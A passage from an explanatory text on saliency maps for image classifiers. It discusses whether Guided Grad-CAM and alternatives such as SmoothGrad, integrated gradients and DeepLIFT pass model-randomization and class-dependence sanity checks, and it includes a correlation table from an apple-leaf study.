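The objections show that Guided Grad-CAM depends at least partly on the model. Its coarse region comes from Grad-CAM, which is sensitive to the weights of the top layers, and its detail depends to some extent on the trained convolutions.

The narrower claim, that the detail hardly depends on the class, is better supported because it can be tested without randomizing weights. Nie and colleagues compared classes in an intact, trained network. Sixt and colleagues did too, comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a random one. The SSIM was very close to 1 for guided backpropagation and similar methods, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods. The concerns about half-random networks don't apply to these comparisons, but Yona and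 Greenfeld's point about single-object photographs still does.

Zheng and colleagues suggest reading the guided picture as the information that reaches the decision, rather than as a score for each pixel. They fed guided pictures back into a ResNet-18 as if they were photographs. The network's predictions were more often correct when its response to the guided picture stayed close to its response to the original. On this reading, the picture can still help researchers study the network, but it would not justify telling a user that a particular whisker raised the score for "tiger cat".

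### Replacing guided backpropagation

Another pixel-level method could replace guided backpropagation in the product. If randomization changed that method's values for the whisker and fur from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.6, the products in the example would become 0.06 and 0.186. The fur would be about three times as bright as the whisker, so the detail would depend on the top layers.

The plain gradient is the simplest choice. It changes between classes and when the weights are randomized, but it is noisy, and multiplying it by a smooth heatmap hides the noise only outside the highlighted region. The result would be sensitive to the weights but would lose most of the clear outlines that made Guided Grad-CAM attractive.

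SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the image. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps changed substantially when the model was trained on random labels. *FedXCrop* reports less encouraging results. The table gives the average rank correlation with the original map over 40 images of apple leaves, as randomization moved down the network.

| Randomized so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
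|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Last feature block as well | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Next four blocks as well | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Next four blocks as well | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Next four blocks as well | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad kept most of its pattern until randomization reached deeper into the convolutional layers, much as guided backpropagation does. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails this randomization test, and warns against relying on its higher hit rate on diseased spots. The test used only one network and a small set of images, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

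Multiplying the gradient by the photograph also brings the image back into the map. Gradient × input does this directly, while integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the photograph, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two images. In Adebayo and colleagues' test, both methods' maps kept the outline of the bird, but their signs were no longer related to those in the original maps. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found, in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, that multiplying by the input carries its structure into the map whatever the weights are. A user who chooses one of these methods should display the signs, because taking absolute values removes the part of the map that changed with the weights.

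DeepLIFT, the reference-based method from the RefineCAM comparison, was the only modified backpropagation method to pass Sixt and colleagues' tests. Most versions of layer-wise relevance propagation failed. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each influence the other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, the maps stopped depending on the later layers, which is good evidence that negative signals preserve the class information.

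DeepLIFT therefore looks like the most promising replacement, but none of these studies multiplied it or any other alternative by a Grad-CAM map. The product would also need a test of whether its detail is correct, because a method that returned different random noise for every set of weights would pass the randomization test too.
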